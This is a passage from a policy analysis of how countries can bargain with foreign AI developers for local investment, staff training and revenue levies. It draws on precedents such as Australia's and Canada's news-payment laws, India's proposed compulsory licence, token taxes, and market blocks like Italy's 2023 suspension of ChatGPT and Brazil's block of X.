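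A bigger problem is that the developer can serve the country from abroad. China's 250% tariff gave carmakers a reason to build there, but a developer usually pays no tariff on requests it answers over the internet. Suppose a local data centre costs it $5 million a year more than using servers elsewhere. If the penalty for refusing is a $2 million fine, it will pay the fine, like the carmakers that paid a 2.5% tariff rather than comply. If the penalty is losing a market worth $20 million a year in profit, it will probably build. The condition therefore has to apply to the sale of the service, because a rule that covers only local data centres gives developers a reason not to build any.

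Few countries have China's market power. By 2017 China accounted for about a third of the world's car production and sales, whereas even the European Union probably provides only about a tenth of a leading American AI developer's revenue. But China's car market was tiny when the first joint ventures began, and foreign firms came because they hoped it would grow. India's AI market is in a similar position.

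Staff are probably the best target for technology-transfer rules, because workers carried much of the knowledge between firms in China's car industry. A person who left Volkswagen's joint venture there could do much the same job at another Chinese carmaker. Most countries, however, have no company that trains frontier models, so engineers who leave a developer's local office are likely to join a bank, a telecoms firm or a university, or to emigrate. They will mostly bring skill in adapting and using models, which is still useful and in demand from many more employers than skill in training them.

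The work that a developer's local staff do also matters. Chinese carmakers learned by watching their partners make cars, but AI developers train their models at home and usually give foreign offices tasks such as sales, customer support and adapting products for local clients. An office of 50 salespeople would teach a country very little about AI. A government could require a certain number of engineering posts and forbid contracts that stop these engineers from joining a local firm. The developer would resist this, because it would be paying to train staff for its customers and perhaps its competitors.

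A joint venture would probably transfer less know-how in AI than it did in cars. Software companies have contributed licences to Chinese ventures before, as Symantec did with its security software when it formed a venture with Huawei in 2007. But a licence to use a program does not teach people how to write it, and a developer could license a model to a local partner without revealing how it trained the model. The country might get a local company that sells the model well but still depends on the developer for every new version.

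The lesson about existing capability suggests that local-content rules suit language data better than chips. Local universities, broadcasters and publishers already have recordings and texts that a foreign supplier would struggle to match, so requiring developers to buy from them would add little to costs. But developers that want to sell in the country may need this data anyway, in which case the rule would change little about what they buy. The work may also end when the data set is complete. Paid work testing each new model in the local language would last longer and teach local teams more about how the models fail.

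It is hard to decide how long the condition should last. Flaig and Stone point out that protected firms often come to rely on their protection. A local-content rule should therefore have an end date. But the Chinese evidence suggests that learning from a foreign partner takes a decade, and AI products change so quickly that a ten-year plan based on today's models would soon be out of date. A government could fix the number of engineering posts for ten years and let the two sides revise the work each year. It could also check regularly whether the engineers are moving to local employers, and end the condition if few of them do.

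## Revenue sharing: payments from digital platforms and proposed AI levies

A country that cannot get useful know-how from a developer can ask for money instead. The nearest precedents are schemes in Australia, Canada and South Africa aimed at making Google and Meta pay local news publishers. Several governments and companies now want AI developers to make similar payments for the text, images and sound they use to train their models.

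### Australia's news code and its successor

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 let the treasurer "designate" a platform, which would then have to bargain with registered news businesses. If the talks failed, arbitrators would choose between the two sides' final offers. Before the code became law, Meta blocked news on Facebook in Australia for about a week, until the government softened the bill.

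No treasurer ever designated a platform, but the threat was enough to make Google and Meta negotiate. They signed more than 30 deals, reportedly worth about A$250 million a year, according to a speech by Senator Henderson, whose party created the code (*News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*). The terms were confidential, so outsiders cannot confirm the sum.

In 2024 Meta said it would not renew its deals. Henderson calls this a breach of the law, but the code did not require a platform to bargain unless the treasurer had designated it. Meta could also have avoided designation by dropping news altogether. The Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament* says the new law closes this loophole.

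That law, the News Bargaining Incentive, took effect on 27 August 2026. Companies with a large search or social media service and more than A$250 million a year in Australian digital advertising revenue owe a percentage of that revenue, whether or not they carry news. Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, names those four as the companies in scope. The rate rose from 2.25% in the April draft to 2.5% and finally to 2.75%, according to Fahey, in *Australia passes law to levy tech giants*.

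A platform can reduce the charge by signing deals with publishers. CCIA's *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), a paper from a lobby group for technology companies, reports that spending on large publishers counts at 1.5 times its value and spending on small and medium-sized ones counts double. The platform also needs deals with at least eight news groups, and no group can account for more than a quarter of the charge.

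A platform with A$4 billion of relevant revenue would owe A$110 million. It could clear this debt by spending A$73.3 million on large publishers or A$55 million on small ones because, as with arms offsets, multipliers credit it with more than it spends. Paying any one large publisher more than A$18.3 million would not reduce the debt further. If the platform signed no deals, it would pay the full A$110 million, which the government would pass on to the news industry. Publishers as a group therefore get more money when platforms refuse to bargain, although those with the best deals may do better individually.

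The government will divide any money it collects using a formula that the University of Technology Sydney calls an international precedent (UTS, 2026). Ten percent goes to the news agency Australian Associated Press and to grants for very small publishers. Companies share the other 90% according to how many editorial staff they employ, with a 20% bonus for staff at businesses that are smaller, regional or remote, or that serve diverse communities. Companies that take the money must maintain their staff numbers for the following year. Publishers can collect from the fund even if they already have deals with the platforms.

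Treasury estimated that a rate of 2.5% would bring in A$200 million to A$250 million, according to Henderson. The opposition wanted more because the 2021 deals had been worth at least that much, and it supported the government in raising the rate to 2.75%. Meta called the draft law "poorly designed, grossly unfair", according to AdNews' *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue* (2026). Researchers at UTS wrote in late August that the platforms had not yet decided whether to make deals, pay the charge or do both.

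The News Bargaining Incentive does not cover AI platforms (AdNews, *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'*, 2026). A company would owe nothing for a chatbot that answers questions from news articles, because the charge applies only to advertising on search and social media services.

### Canada: Google paid and Meta removed news

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 required the largest search and social media companies to bargain with news businesses whose work appeared on their services. A company could get an exemption by voluntarily paying enough. The government estimated that Google would owe about C$172 million a year and Meta about C$62 million.

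Google threatened to remove news links, then agreed to pay C$100 million a year, rising with inflation. In October 2024 the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, exempted Google for five years. The non-profit Canadian Journalism Collective divides the money among news outlets according to the hours their journalists work. Private broadcasters can receive at most 30% of the money and the public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, at most 7%.

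Meta instead blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in August 2023, so the law no longer applied to it. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian university research group, found that in the first year news outlets lost about 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on the two platforms. They gained little elsewhere, so their total engagement on social media fell by about 43%. Almost a third of local outlets stopped posting on social media.

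These engagement figures probably overstate the loss of readers, because many people visit news sites directly or through search. During Australia's week without news on Facebook in 2021, visits to Australian news sites from within the country fell by about 13%, according to the analytics company Chartbeat. Meta lost much less than the publishers. In August 2023 Reuters reported data companies' estimates that the number of Canadians using Facebook each day, and the time they spent there, had hardly changed since the block began.

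Three years later, Meta was still blocking news in Canada but had begun preliminary talks with the government (Murray, 2026, *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains*). Meta's Canadian policy director hoped to bring news back by the end of 2026 as part of a trade agreement with the United States, according to a Politico report quoted in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026). Unifor, a union that represents journalists, wrote a letter protesting over reports that ministers had been close to exempting Meta before the trade talks failed in August (Unifor, 2026, *Standing up for the Online News Act*). The culture minister, Marc Miller, would not discuss the talks with Meta (Global News, *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says*).

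*Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (howardalaw, 2026) reports that Miller has also said the news law and a similar one for streaming services "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would". Meanwhile, the government has turned to public money. *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (Geist, 2026) counts roughly C$1.5 billion of new or renewed support for culture and news in the 2026 budget and argues that Canada has largely abandoned its attempt to make platforms pay.

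Google and Facebook reacted differently because people use Google to look for news, so removing it would have made the product worse, while Facebook could drop news and keep its users and advertisers. When a payment depends on an optional part of a service, the company can avoid paying, with little loss, by removing that part. Australia's new charge prevents this by taxing all the advertising on the service.

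### South Africa's media inquiry

In 2023, South Africa's Competition Commission opened an inquiry under competition law into whether digital platforms were harming the news media. It can order remedies if it finds such harm. Its provisional report in February 2025 proposed that Google pay R300 million to R500 million a year for three to five years. The final report in November 2025 accepted a package of funding and other support from Google worth R688 million over five years, or about R138 million a year, which is 28% to 46% of the annual sum first proposed. The package supports community and local-language media as well as national publishers.

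The inquiry also covered AI companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. They mainly undertook to provide support in kind, such as training and technical help for newsrooms, and did not match Google's funding. South Africa could point to advertising that Google had taken from publishers over many years, but it was harder to show what publishers had so far lost to chatbots.

| Country | Payment | Dollars a year | Per resident |
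|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Deals under the 2021 code, reportedly A$250 million a year | $178 million | $6.40 |
| Canada | Google's C$100 million a year | About $70 million | $1.70 |
| South Africa | Google's R688 million over five years | About $8 million | $0.12 |

The per-resident sums differ by a factor of about 50, partly because of differences in income and advertising spending. Australia also had two companies paying, and its government had threatened them with binding arbitration.

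### Mistral's levy

In March 2026 Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, proposed a similar payment for AI. Every commercial provider that sells AI models in Europe, wherever it is based, would pay a share of its European revenue, according to Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe*. The money would go to a central European fund for new creative work and the cultural sector. Tech.eu cites a report that the rate would be 1% to 5%, but Mistral did not confirm this.

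In return, developers would get protection from lawsuits over training on material that is publicly available online. European law already lets them train on such material unless its owner has opted out, but creators and developers still disagree about how this rule works. Mensch said the levy would not replace licences, and that creators could still sell access to their work for uses other than training.

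The proposal would suit Mistral partly because American and Chinese competitors, which Mistral says trained their models under looser copyright rules, would have to pay when they sell in Europe. A European developer probably also has more to fear from European courts, so the legal protection would be worth more to it. But Mistral would pay a larger share of its total revenue than an American developer. If Mistral earned 60% of its revenue in Europe and OpenAI earned 10%, a 1% levy would cost Mistral 0.6% of its worldwide revenue and OpenAI 0.1%.

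### India's compulsory licence

In December 2025 a committee led by India's industry department, the DPIIT, published a working paper proposing a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had obtained lawfully, and the owners could not refuse. Once a developer began earning money from a model, it would owe a royalty set as a percentage of its global revenue. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and a single body would collect the money and distribute it to creators.

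The plan has stalled. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026 but had not produced it as of October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

A court ruling has meanwhile weakened the case for paying. According to *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026), the Delhi High Court refused in July 2026 to stop OpenAI from using articles by the news agency ANI, in the first Indian decision on whether training a model infringes copyright. The judge provisionally found that OpenAI's training counted as fair dealing, which needs no licence. The judge also said that nobody could afford to develop a model if it required licences from many sources, and that a ban would hurt Indian developers and millions of ChatGPT users, many of whom use it without paying. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against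 ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, notes that the ruling concerns the facts of ANI's case, so courts could still require licences in others.

The ruling matters to any government that wants to offer developers legal protection in exchange for money. A developer that faces a real risk of damages or a ban will pay to remove that risk. If courts decide that training is already legal, developers have no reason to pay for protection, and the government has to require payment by law. Mistral's plan has the same weakness, though creators have more bargaining power under European law because they can opt out of having their work used for training.

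In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill that would require developers to pay the owners of copyrighted works used in training, and sent it to the lower house. Payments would take account of the developer's size, and the rates would be set later through negotiation and regulation.

### What 1% would raise

OpenAI's $50 billion a year and Anthropic's $17 billion a quarter come to about $118 billion a year. The table applies the rough market shares and 40% margin from the earlier bargaining examples to that total.

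| Market | Share of revenue | Local sales | 1% of local sales | 1% of global revenue | Profit from the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10% | $11.8 billion | $118 million | $1.18 billion | $4.7 billion |
| India | 2% | $2.4 billion | $24 million | $1.18 billion | $0.9 billion |
| South Africa | 0.2% | $236 million | $2.4 million | $1.18 billion | $0.09 billion |

A levy on local sales would raise little for now. At 1%, the European Union would collect less from these two companies than Australia expects from its news levy, which would have raised about $142 million to $178 million at the 2.5% rate. South Africa's $2.4 million would pay for a modest training programme. The sums would grow quickly if sales grew quickly, but the fund would have to share them among a very large number of creators.

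Because India's royalty would be charged on global revenue, a 1% rate would cost the two companies $1.18 billion a year, more than the $0.9 billion they would lose by leaving India. A developer earns more by leaving whenever the rate on global revenue exceeds its local margin multiplied by the country's share of its global revenue. On these figures, the limit is 4% for the European Union, 0.8% for India and 0.08% for South Africa, before counting any precedent cost. The true limit for India is probably lower, because so many of its users pay nothing.

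A levy on global revenue also cannot work if many countries adopt it. If 20 countries each took 1%, they would together take a fifth of the developer's revenue, including revenue from countries that charged nothing. A country could avoid this by charging a higher rate on local sales instead, and other governments could do the same without taxing the same revenue twice.

### Objections and replies

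The most common objection is that developers will leave. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) favour taxing AI use but accept in *Position* that innovative companies tend to move to places with lower taxes. However, a company cannot avoid a levy on sales by moving its headquarters, because the levy depends on where its customers are. It would have to stop selling in the country. Few developers would give up a market with a 40% margin to avoid a levy of 1% to 5% of local revenue, unless they expected the levy to spread to other countries.

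A levy on revenue can also hurt start-ups, since companies may owe it even while losing money. India's plan delays payment until a model earns money, and Irwin and colleagues would exempt companies below a revenue threshold, as Australia does. But a high threshold can leave only foreign companies liable. CCIA uses this to argue that Australia's charge discriminates against American firms, and US officials have threatened tariffs over similar taxes on digital services. Mistral's version would charge local and foreign companies alike, which makes it easier to defend but would cost European start-ups more.

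Creators object to losing the right to refuse. Under India's plan, a novelist could not keep her work out of AI training, and a large publisher that could negotiate a high price would have to accept the standard rate. Supporters reply that the right is worth little to most creators, who cannot tell whether a model has learned from their work and cannot afford to sue. They argue that a compulsory licence would at least pay these creators something. One compromise would let creators opt out of both the training and the payment, though the developer would then have to show that it had honoured the choice.

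Dividing the money is also difficult because nobody can reliably measure how much one article contributes to a model's answers. Australia and Canada avoid this problem by paying publishers according to their staff, which rewards employing journalists but may do little for musicians, translators or people who write for free. A levy benefits the whole country only if the fund spends the money well. Neither Mistral nor the Indian committee proposed spending the money on computing power or AI training, but a government could set aside part of it for these purposes.

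### Where AI revenue is earned

A levy on local revenue needs a rule for what counts as local because, as with South Africa's 4% measure, billing from abroad can shrink the base. If customers in Kenya pay a developer's Irish subsidiary $100 million a year, and the developer's Nairobi office receives only a $5 million marketing fee, a 1% levy on the office's revenue would raise $50,000, compared with $1 million from a 1% levy on the customers' payments.

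Foreign companies that sell digital services to consumers in the European Union must already charge value-added tax at the rate of the customer's country. They determine the country from evidence such as the billing address, the bank's location and the IP address. A government could use the same records to calculate an AI levy if it could get the developer to register and report.

Revenue from business customers is harder to assign to a country. A London-based bank might buy one subscription for staff in 30 countries. If the developer reports the sale where it sends the invoice, Britain gets the whole levy, even if half the staff work in India. An app sold in Nigeria might send its users' questions to a model through a server in Virginia, and the model's developer may see only an American customer.

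Resale through cloud companies also makes it harder to decide which revenue to levy. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 to use an Anthropic model, and Amazon keeps $20. A levy on developers might cover only the $80 that Anthropic receives, while a levy on both companies' full receipts would count that $80 twice. The simplest answer is to charge whoever bills the final customer and let that company recover the cost from its supplier. Almost half of Anthropic's sales come through partners, so the choice affects a large part of the levy base.

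Bundling AI with other products allows a company to report almost no AI revenue. Suppose an office suite costs $12 a month without an AI assistant, the assistant alone costs $20, and the two together cost $24. Tax officials could divide the $24 in proportion to the separate prices, which would attribute $15 to the AI. Or they could count only what customers pay for the bundle beyond the price of the suite, which is $12. If the company stopped selling the parts separately, officials would have no prices to compare, and it could argue that the assistant was a free feature.

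Google can put its model into search, email and phones and earn the money from advertising more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic can. A levy limited to the sale of AI would therefore favour large companies with many other products. Australia avoids the same problem by charging all advertising on a covered service, regardless of how much of it came from news. That makes the levy harder to avoid but gives companies more reason to call it a tax unrelated to news.

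### Taxing use instead of revenue

Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and developers usually charge business customers by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, a developer would pay the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold. The country where the customer uses the model would collect the tax, even if the servers were abroad, so moving the computing to a low-tax country would not reduce the tax.

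Irwin and colleagues suggest three ways of checking that a developer reports honestly. The cloud company that runs the model could keep its own count, which tax officials would compare with the developer's. If officials could not verify the count, they could charge a standard amount based on typical use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors could inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods are unsolved research problems, so only inspection, the most intrusive method, would work today.

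The checks are difficult because tokens are not a standard unit. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on the model and the language. If a sentence took twice as many tokens in Amharic as in English, an Ethiopian user could pay twice the tax for the same answer. Irwin and colleagues propose separate standard rates for different languages. A developer could also hide tokens that the model uses for reasoning before it answers, or secretly serve customers a cheaper model than the one they paid for.

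A tax calculated as a percentage of the bill would raise nothing from an assistant bundled free with an office suite, because users are not billed for its tokens. To tax that use, the government would need a fixed charge for each token. Suppose it charged 20 cents per million tokens and a free chatbot had ten million local users, each using a million tokens a month. The developer would owe $24 million a year on users who paid it nothing, and it would probably restrict or withdraw the free version.

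Falling prices make a fixed charge harder to set. A charge of 20 cents per million tokens is a 10% tax when a million tokens cost $2, but a 40% tax when they cost 50 cents. The government would have to revise the charge often, and developers would not know how much they would owe when planning their prices. A percentage charge adjusts automatically but loses the advantage of being based on usage.

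Irwin and colleagues would also tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one company sells to another would be exempt. This is good tax design because it avoids taxing the same work at each stage of production. But Anthropic earns most of its revenue from large business customers, and the tax would miss that revenue unless the government also taxed the finished products those customers sell. It would also miss companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. To find these companies, Irwin and colleagues suggest monitoring the chips, perhaps through an international register.

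For a country that buys AI, the tax's biggest practical weakness is that it relies on the cloud company to keep the records. Kenya cannot easily inspect servers in Virginia, and a cloud company with no Kenyan business has little reason to help. The European Union could demand the records as a condition of selling there. A smaller country could start with records available at home, such as card payments to foreign developers and invoices sent to its own banks, telecoms companies and ministries. These would support an ordinary levy on revenue, which would be less precise than a token count but require inspecting far fewer machines.

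## What happened when countries withheld access

A levy or training quota binds a foreign company only if the company loses something by refusing it. Since 2023, several governments have shut a product or service out of their markets. Indonesia and Saudi Arabia did so to obtain investment, and the others did so to make a company obey an existing law. None of these governments closed its market to an AI developer to get computing power or a share of revenue, but these cases are still the best evidence of how long companies hold out and what they give up to return.

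### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It cited the leak, the lack of age checks and doubts about OpenAI's right to train on personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian visitors itself, so the Garante did not need to block the website, and it refunded recent subscribers.

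In an April press release, *ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante set out its terms. OpenAI had until the end of the month to publish a clear privacy notice, name a valid legal basis for training, let people correct their data or object to its use, and ask users to confirm their age. It also had to run a public information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and introduce proper age verification by 30 September.

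OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, after four weeks. It had expanded its privacy policy, added a form that let European users keep their chats out of training, and created a way to erase inaccurate information, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The Garante accepted these measures, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

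The Garante found that OpenAI had fallen short on the later duties, because it had not carried out the campaign and its age checks were inadequate. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million for these and other violations. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the rules, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the leak, and Italy lost the power to rule on the case once the Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European base in February 2024. OpenAI made the changes required to return to the Italian market, but it paid no fine over the duties that came afterwards.

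The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky studied how the suspension affected programmers by comparing activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy and neighbouring countries before and after the block. Their first draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covered about 8,000 users and reported that output fell by around 50% in the first two working days. That figure counted only releases of finished software, which are rare, by users who listed an employer. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

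The version that replaced it, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two working days without ChatGPT, perhaps because they had been losing time to its mistakes. Programmers overall resolved fewer reported problems. A block would probably disrupt far more work today, since programmers now hand whole tasks to AI.

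Many Italians looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher on a 100-point scale than Kreitmeir and Raschky's model predicted, and they averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%. *Beyond Code* (2025) later found that VPN searches returned to their previous level once ChatGPT was available again. These figures don't measure how many people got around the block.

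### Indonesia and the iPhone 16

Indonesia requires phones to have 40% local content. A manufacturer can meet the rule by investing in local innovation instead of making parts there, and Apple had taken this route by running academies for app developers. Apple fell short of its commitments for 2020 to 2023, and in October 2024 the government banned sales of the iPhone 16.

Apple offered to invest $10 million, then $100 million, then $1 billion, according to MacRumors (2025). The last offer was for a plant on the island of Batam to make AirTags, Apple's tracking devices. The investment minister welcomed it, but the industry minister refused to lift the ban because an AirTag is an accessory, not a phone part, Fortune (2025) reported. Two weeks later the industry ministry put the plant's real value at $200 million, according to ANTARA, the state news agency.

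Indonesia and Apple reached a deal on 26 February 2025. Apple would build an accessories factory in Bandung, finance a $150 million AirTag plant in Batam and set up a research centre, Fortune (2025) reported. The Batam plant was partly a penalty for the earlier shortfall, and Apple also paid $10 million it still owed, according to Asia News Network's *Indonesia, Apple agree to lift iPhone 16 sales ban*. The phone went on sale in April, about six months after the ban. In the meantime, some Indonesians brought phones back from abroad, and officials seized smuggled ones.

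Apple does not publish its Indonesian sales, so its loss is unclear. The government's position was strong because customs officers can stop phones at the border and because most Indonesians use other brands. In the bargaining model, U, the country's loss from a failed deal, was small.

Apple's progress since then is less certain. The investment minister said the Batam plant would be ready in February 2026 (The Jakarta Post, 2025). The first phase was under construction in July 2025 (Batam News Asia, 2025), but there is no clear confirmation that production has begun. Asia News Network reported that the plant would supply 65% of the world's AirTags, while MacRumors reported 20%.

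### Brazil and X

On 30 August 2024, Brazilian Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes ordered internet providers to block the social network X. The company had refused to suspend accounts accused of spreading disinformation, had not paid its fines and had closed its Brazilian office, leaving no legal representative in the country. X lost about 20 million users, and the rival network Bluesky gained more than two million within days.

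The judge also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, which shares an owner with X, and threatened to fine people R$50,000 a day for using a VPN to reach X. In mid-September X moved its traffic to servers shared with many other websites, and some Brazilians briefly regained access. X then gave way, suspending the accounts, appointing a representative and paying fines of about R$28.6 million ($5 million). The court restored access on 8 October, after 39 days.

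X gave up more than its finances alone would explain, since Brazil brought in only a small part of its advertising revenue. The Brazilian business of Starlink, which has the same owner, may have mattered more. A government gains leverage when a company's owner has other business in the country to lose, such as Google's search and advertising.

### Saudi Arabia's headquarters rule

Saudi Arabia used public contracts instead of a ban. In February 2021 it announced that it would limit government contracts with foreign companies that had no regional headquarters in the kingdom, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The rule took effect in January 2024.

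A headquarters must provide strategic direction to the company's regional business and carry out at least three other approved activities. The licence costs only about $3,200 in the first year (10,000 riyals at the start plus 2,000 riyals a year), according to Mayer Brown's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia launches Regional Headquarters Program* (2023). The government also gives each headquarters a zero rate of corporate income tax for 30 years, as Vistra's *What you need to know about Saudi Arabia's local headquarters rule* explains, so some firms may have come for the tax relief rather than the contracts.

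The government says the number of licences rose from more than 350 in early 2024 to more than 700 in January 2026. Far fewer offices may be operating. *Riyadh mandate revisited*, an article on an anonymous website, put the number at about 350, but nobody has confirmed this. Some firms have also kept their old base. Visa, for example, now has regional head offices in both Dubai and Riyadh, according to Semafor.

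The Saudi government has tried to distinguish real offices from those that exist only on paper. Tax rules published in February 2024 require a headquarters to show economic substance and set fines for violations, according to PwC's *Saudi Arabia* (2024). But the government has also softened the contract rule. Since late 2025, agencies have been able to apply for exemptions for projects worth less than $267,000, for highly technical work, and for foreign bids at least 25% below local ones. Buyers have trouble excluding companies when only a few make the specialised product they need, as is often the case with frontier AI.

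### Blocks of AI services since 2025

In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator had the Chinese developer DeepSeek withdraw its chatbot from local app stores. People who had already installed it could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Downloads resumed after ten weeks, once DeepSeek had changed its privacy policy. Italy had less success. When its data protection authority, the Garante, asked how DeepSeek handled personal data, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

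In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. All three countries said they would restore access if xAI fixed the problem.

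Malaysia, the Philippines and Indonesia lifted their blocks on Grok within about three weeks. According to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026), Grok was back in all three countries by 26 January. But according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, Indonesia restored access only on 1 February, after X gave a written commitment to prevent misuse. The Indonesian ministry said it would keep verifying the company's measures and could reimpose the block, according to Marketing-Interactive. It is hard to judge how much pressure the three countries added, because European regulators were also pressing xAI over the images that prompted the blocks.

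Sweden's Government Offices, which serve the prime minister and the ministries, acted as a customer when they blocked ChatGPT and Claude on work computers on 26 October 2026 (Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026)). Their head of digitalisation said that using AI from developers with no formal agreement could harm information security, according to InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026). Staff can still use Microsoft's Copilot, and some can reach both blocked models through an internal platform. Copilot relies heavily on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI still earns some money from the ministries.

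| Service or product | How the state withheld access | How long | What the company did to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Order to stop processing personal data | 4 weeks | New privacy notices, opt-outs and an age question |
| iPhone 16, Indonesia, 2024–25 | Refusal of a sales certificate | About 6 months | Paid $10 million and promised two factories and a research centre |
| X, Brazil, 2024 | Network block and frozen bank accounts | 39 days | Suspended accounts, named a representative and settled fines |
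| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Removal from app stores | 10 weeks, for new users only | Changed its privacy policy |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Network block | About 3 weeks | Written commitment to prevent misuse |

All five companies came back, but the sample is favourable. Meta, by contrast, has kept news off its Canadian services for three years to avoid paying for it. Most of the concessions in the table were also cheap, since changing a privacy policy costs far less than reserving computing power for a country's universities. Only Indonesia won a large investment, and its dispute was over a physical product.

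A developer's home government can also withhold access to its models. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling them worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). A buying country can use access to its market as leverage only while the developer is free to sell there.

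### Levers on an AI developer

A regulator can block an online service by ordering internet providers to stop directing users to its address or to drop traffic sent there. Brazil had to reach more than 20,000 providers to block X. Blocks are weakest when a company uses shared servers, as X did, because providers may have to cut off unrelated websites too. They also miss much business use. A bank's software may send requests to a model from a data centre abroad, so the local provider sees only traffic between the bank and its servers there.

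Removing an app from app stores is simpler, because a government needs to persuade only Apple and Google. Removal stops new users from installing the app but usually leaves existing copies and the website working. This limits the harm to the public, which makes the threat easier to carry out. Suppose a developer gains 50,000 subscribers a month in a country, each paying $5 a month. If a freeze on new accounts kept them away for good, each month of the freeze would cost the developer $3 million in sales over the following year, without affecting existing subscribers.

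Governments could also tell banks and card companies to refuse payments to a developer. This would cut off its revenue without affecting free users, unless the developer responded by withdrawing the free version. But the block could miss some payments. A customer who subscribes through a phone pays Apple or Google rather than the developer, and a multinational may pay for its local staff from a head office abroad.

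A regulator can ban cloud companies from reselling a model to local customers. The companies will probably obey, since many have more to lose in the country than the developer does. Customers may still be able to buy the model from the same companies' operations in a neighbouring country, unless the rule covers those sales too.

Governments can withhold public contracts without blocking a service, and this can be a small step. In Sweden, an official opens the service only after the developer has signed an agreement. But a ministry that buys office software with AI built in may unknowingly buy the excluded model, so tenders should require bidders to name every model in their product.

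Data-centre permits give the state the most power before construction begins, but it can keep some of that power by granting permission in phases. If a developer's capacity is due to grow in stages, as OpenAI's is in India, officials could approve each expansion only after the benefits promised for the previous phase had arrived. The permit binds the company that owns the building, which may need a contract with the developer before it can promise anything on the developer's behalf.

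A government can close part of its market instead of all of it. Scribner (2026) pointed out in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* that US states can already restrict who uses AI, what it can do and where people can use it. A country could likewise keep a developer out of schools or hospitals until the developer met its commitments.

### How users and sellers get round a condition

VPNs are the best-known way around a block, but many companies forbid them on work devices, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note. Evasion is therefore easier for individuals than for the large customers that provide most of a developer's revenue. Some users also register accounts abroad or ask friends there to do it. Others buy access from resellers, who pay for accounts where the service is available and sell the use of them where it is blocked.

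Evasion of a block weakens a government's bargaining position mainly when paying customers can do it. In the earlier example, the developer would lose M, $20 million a year, by leaving, and the country would lose U, $12 million, which supported a transfer of $4 million. If 30% of all use survived a block, both losses would shrink by 30%, and so would the transfer, to $2.8 million. But if most evaders used the free version, the country might recover half its loss while the developer recovered only a tenth of its revenue. M would then be $18 million and U $6 million, and the transfer would rise to $6 million.

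Access through other software is harder to restrict, because users can reach the model without trying to evade anything. During Italy's suspension, GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working. A condition on "ChatGPT" would miss every product that uses the same model under another name. Applying the condition to the model would cover those products, but thousands of small software companies might then have to find out whose model they were using. A government could reduce that burden by applying the rule only to products with local sales above a threshold.

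Users can also switch to open-weight models, which they can run locally without breaking any condition. A blocked company may return sooner for fear of losing customers, as X may have done when Bluesky grew, but if the block lasts long enough for those customers to leave, the company has less reason to pay to return.

Sellers can comply with a country's conditions on paper without providing what it wanted. A company with a Saudi licence may have few staff in its office there, and Apple first offered accessories in place of phone parts. Sellers can also reorganise so that the company that signed the agreement is beyond the country's reach. OpenAI's creation of an Irish subsidiary ended Italy's case, though the Rome court made no finding about why OpenAI set it up. A country can guard against this by having the parent company sign as well as the local one, and by stating in the agreement that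 the seller's duties continue if it reorganises.

### Keeping a developer to its promises

Once a government has opened its market, a developer's incentive to keep its promise depends on what it would lose by breaking it. Suppose the remaining work would cost C, the penalty for not doing it is F, and the chance of the developer being caught and made to pay is p. A developer that cares only about money will do the work if pF is greater than C.

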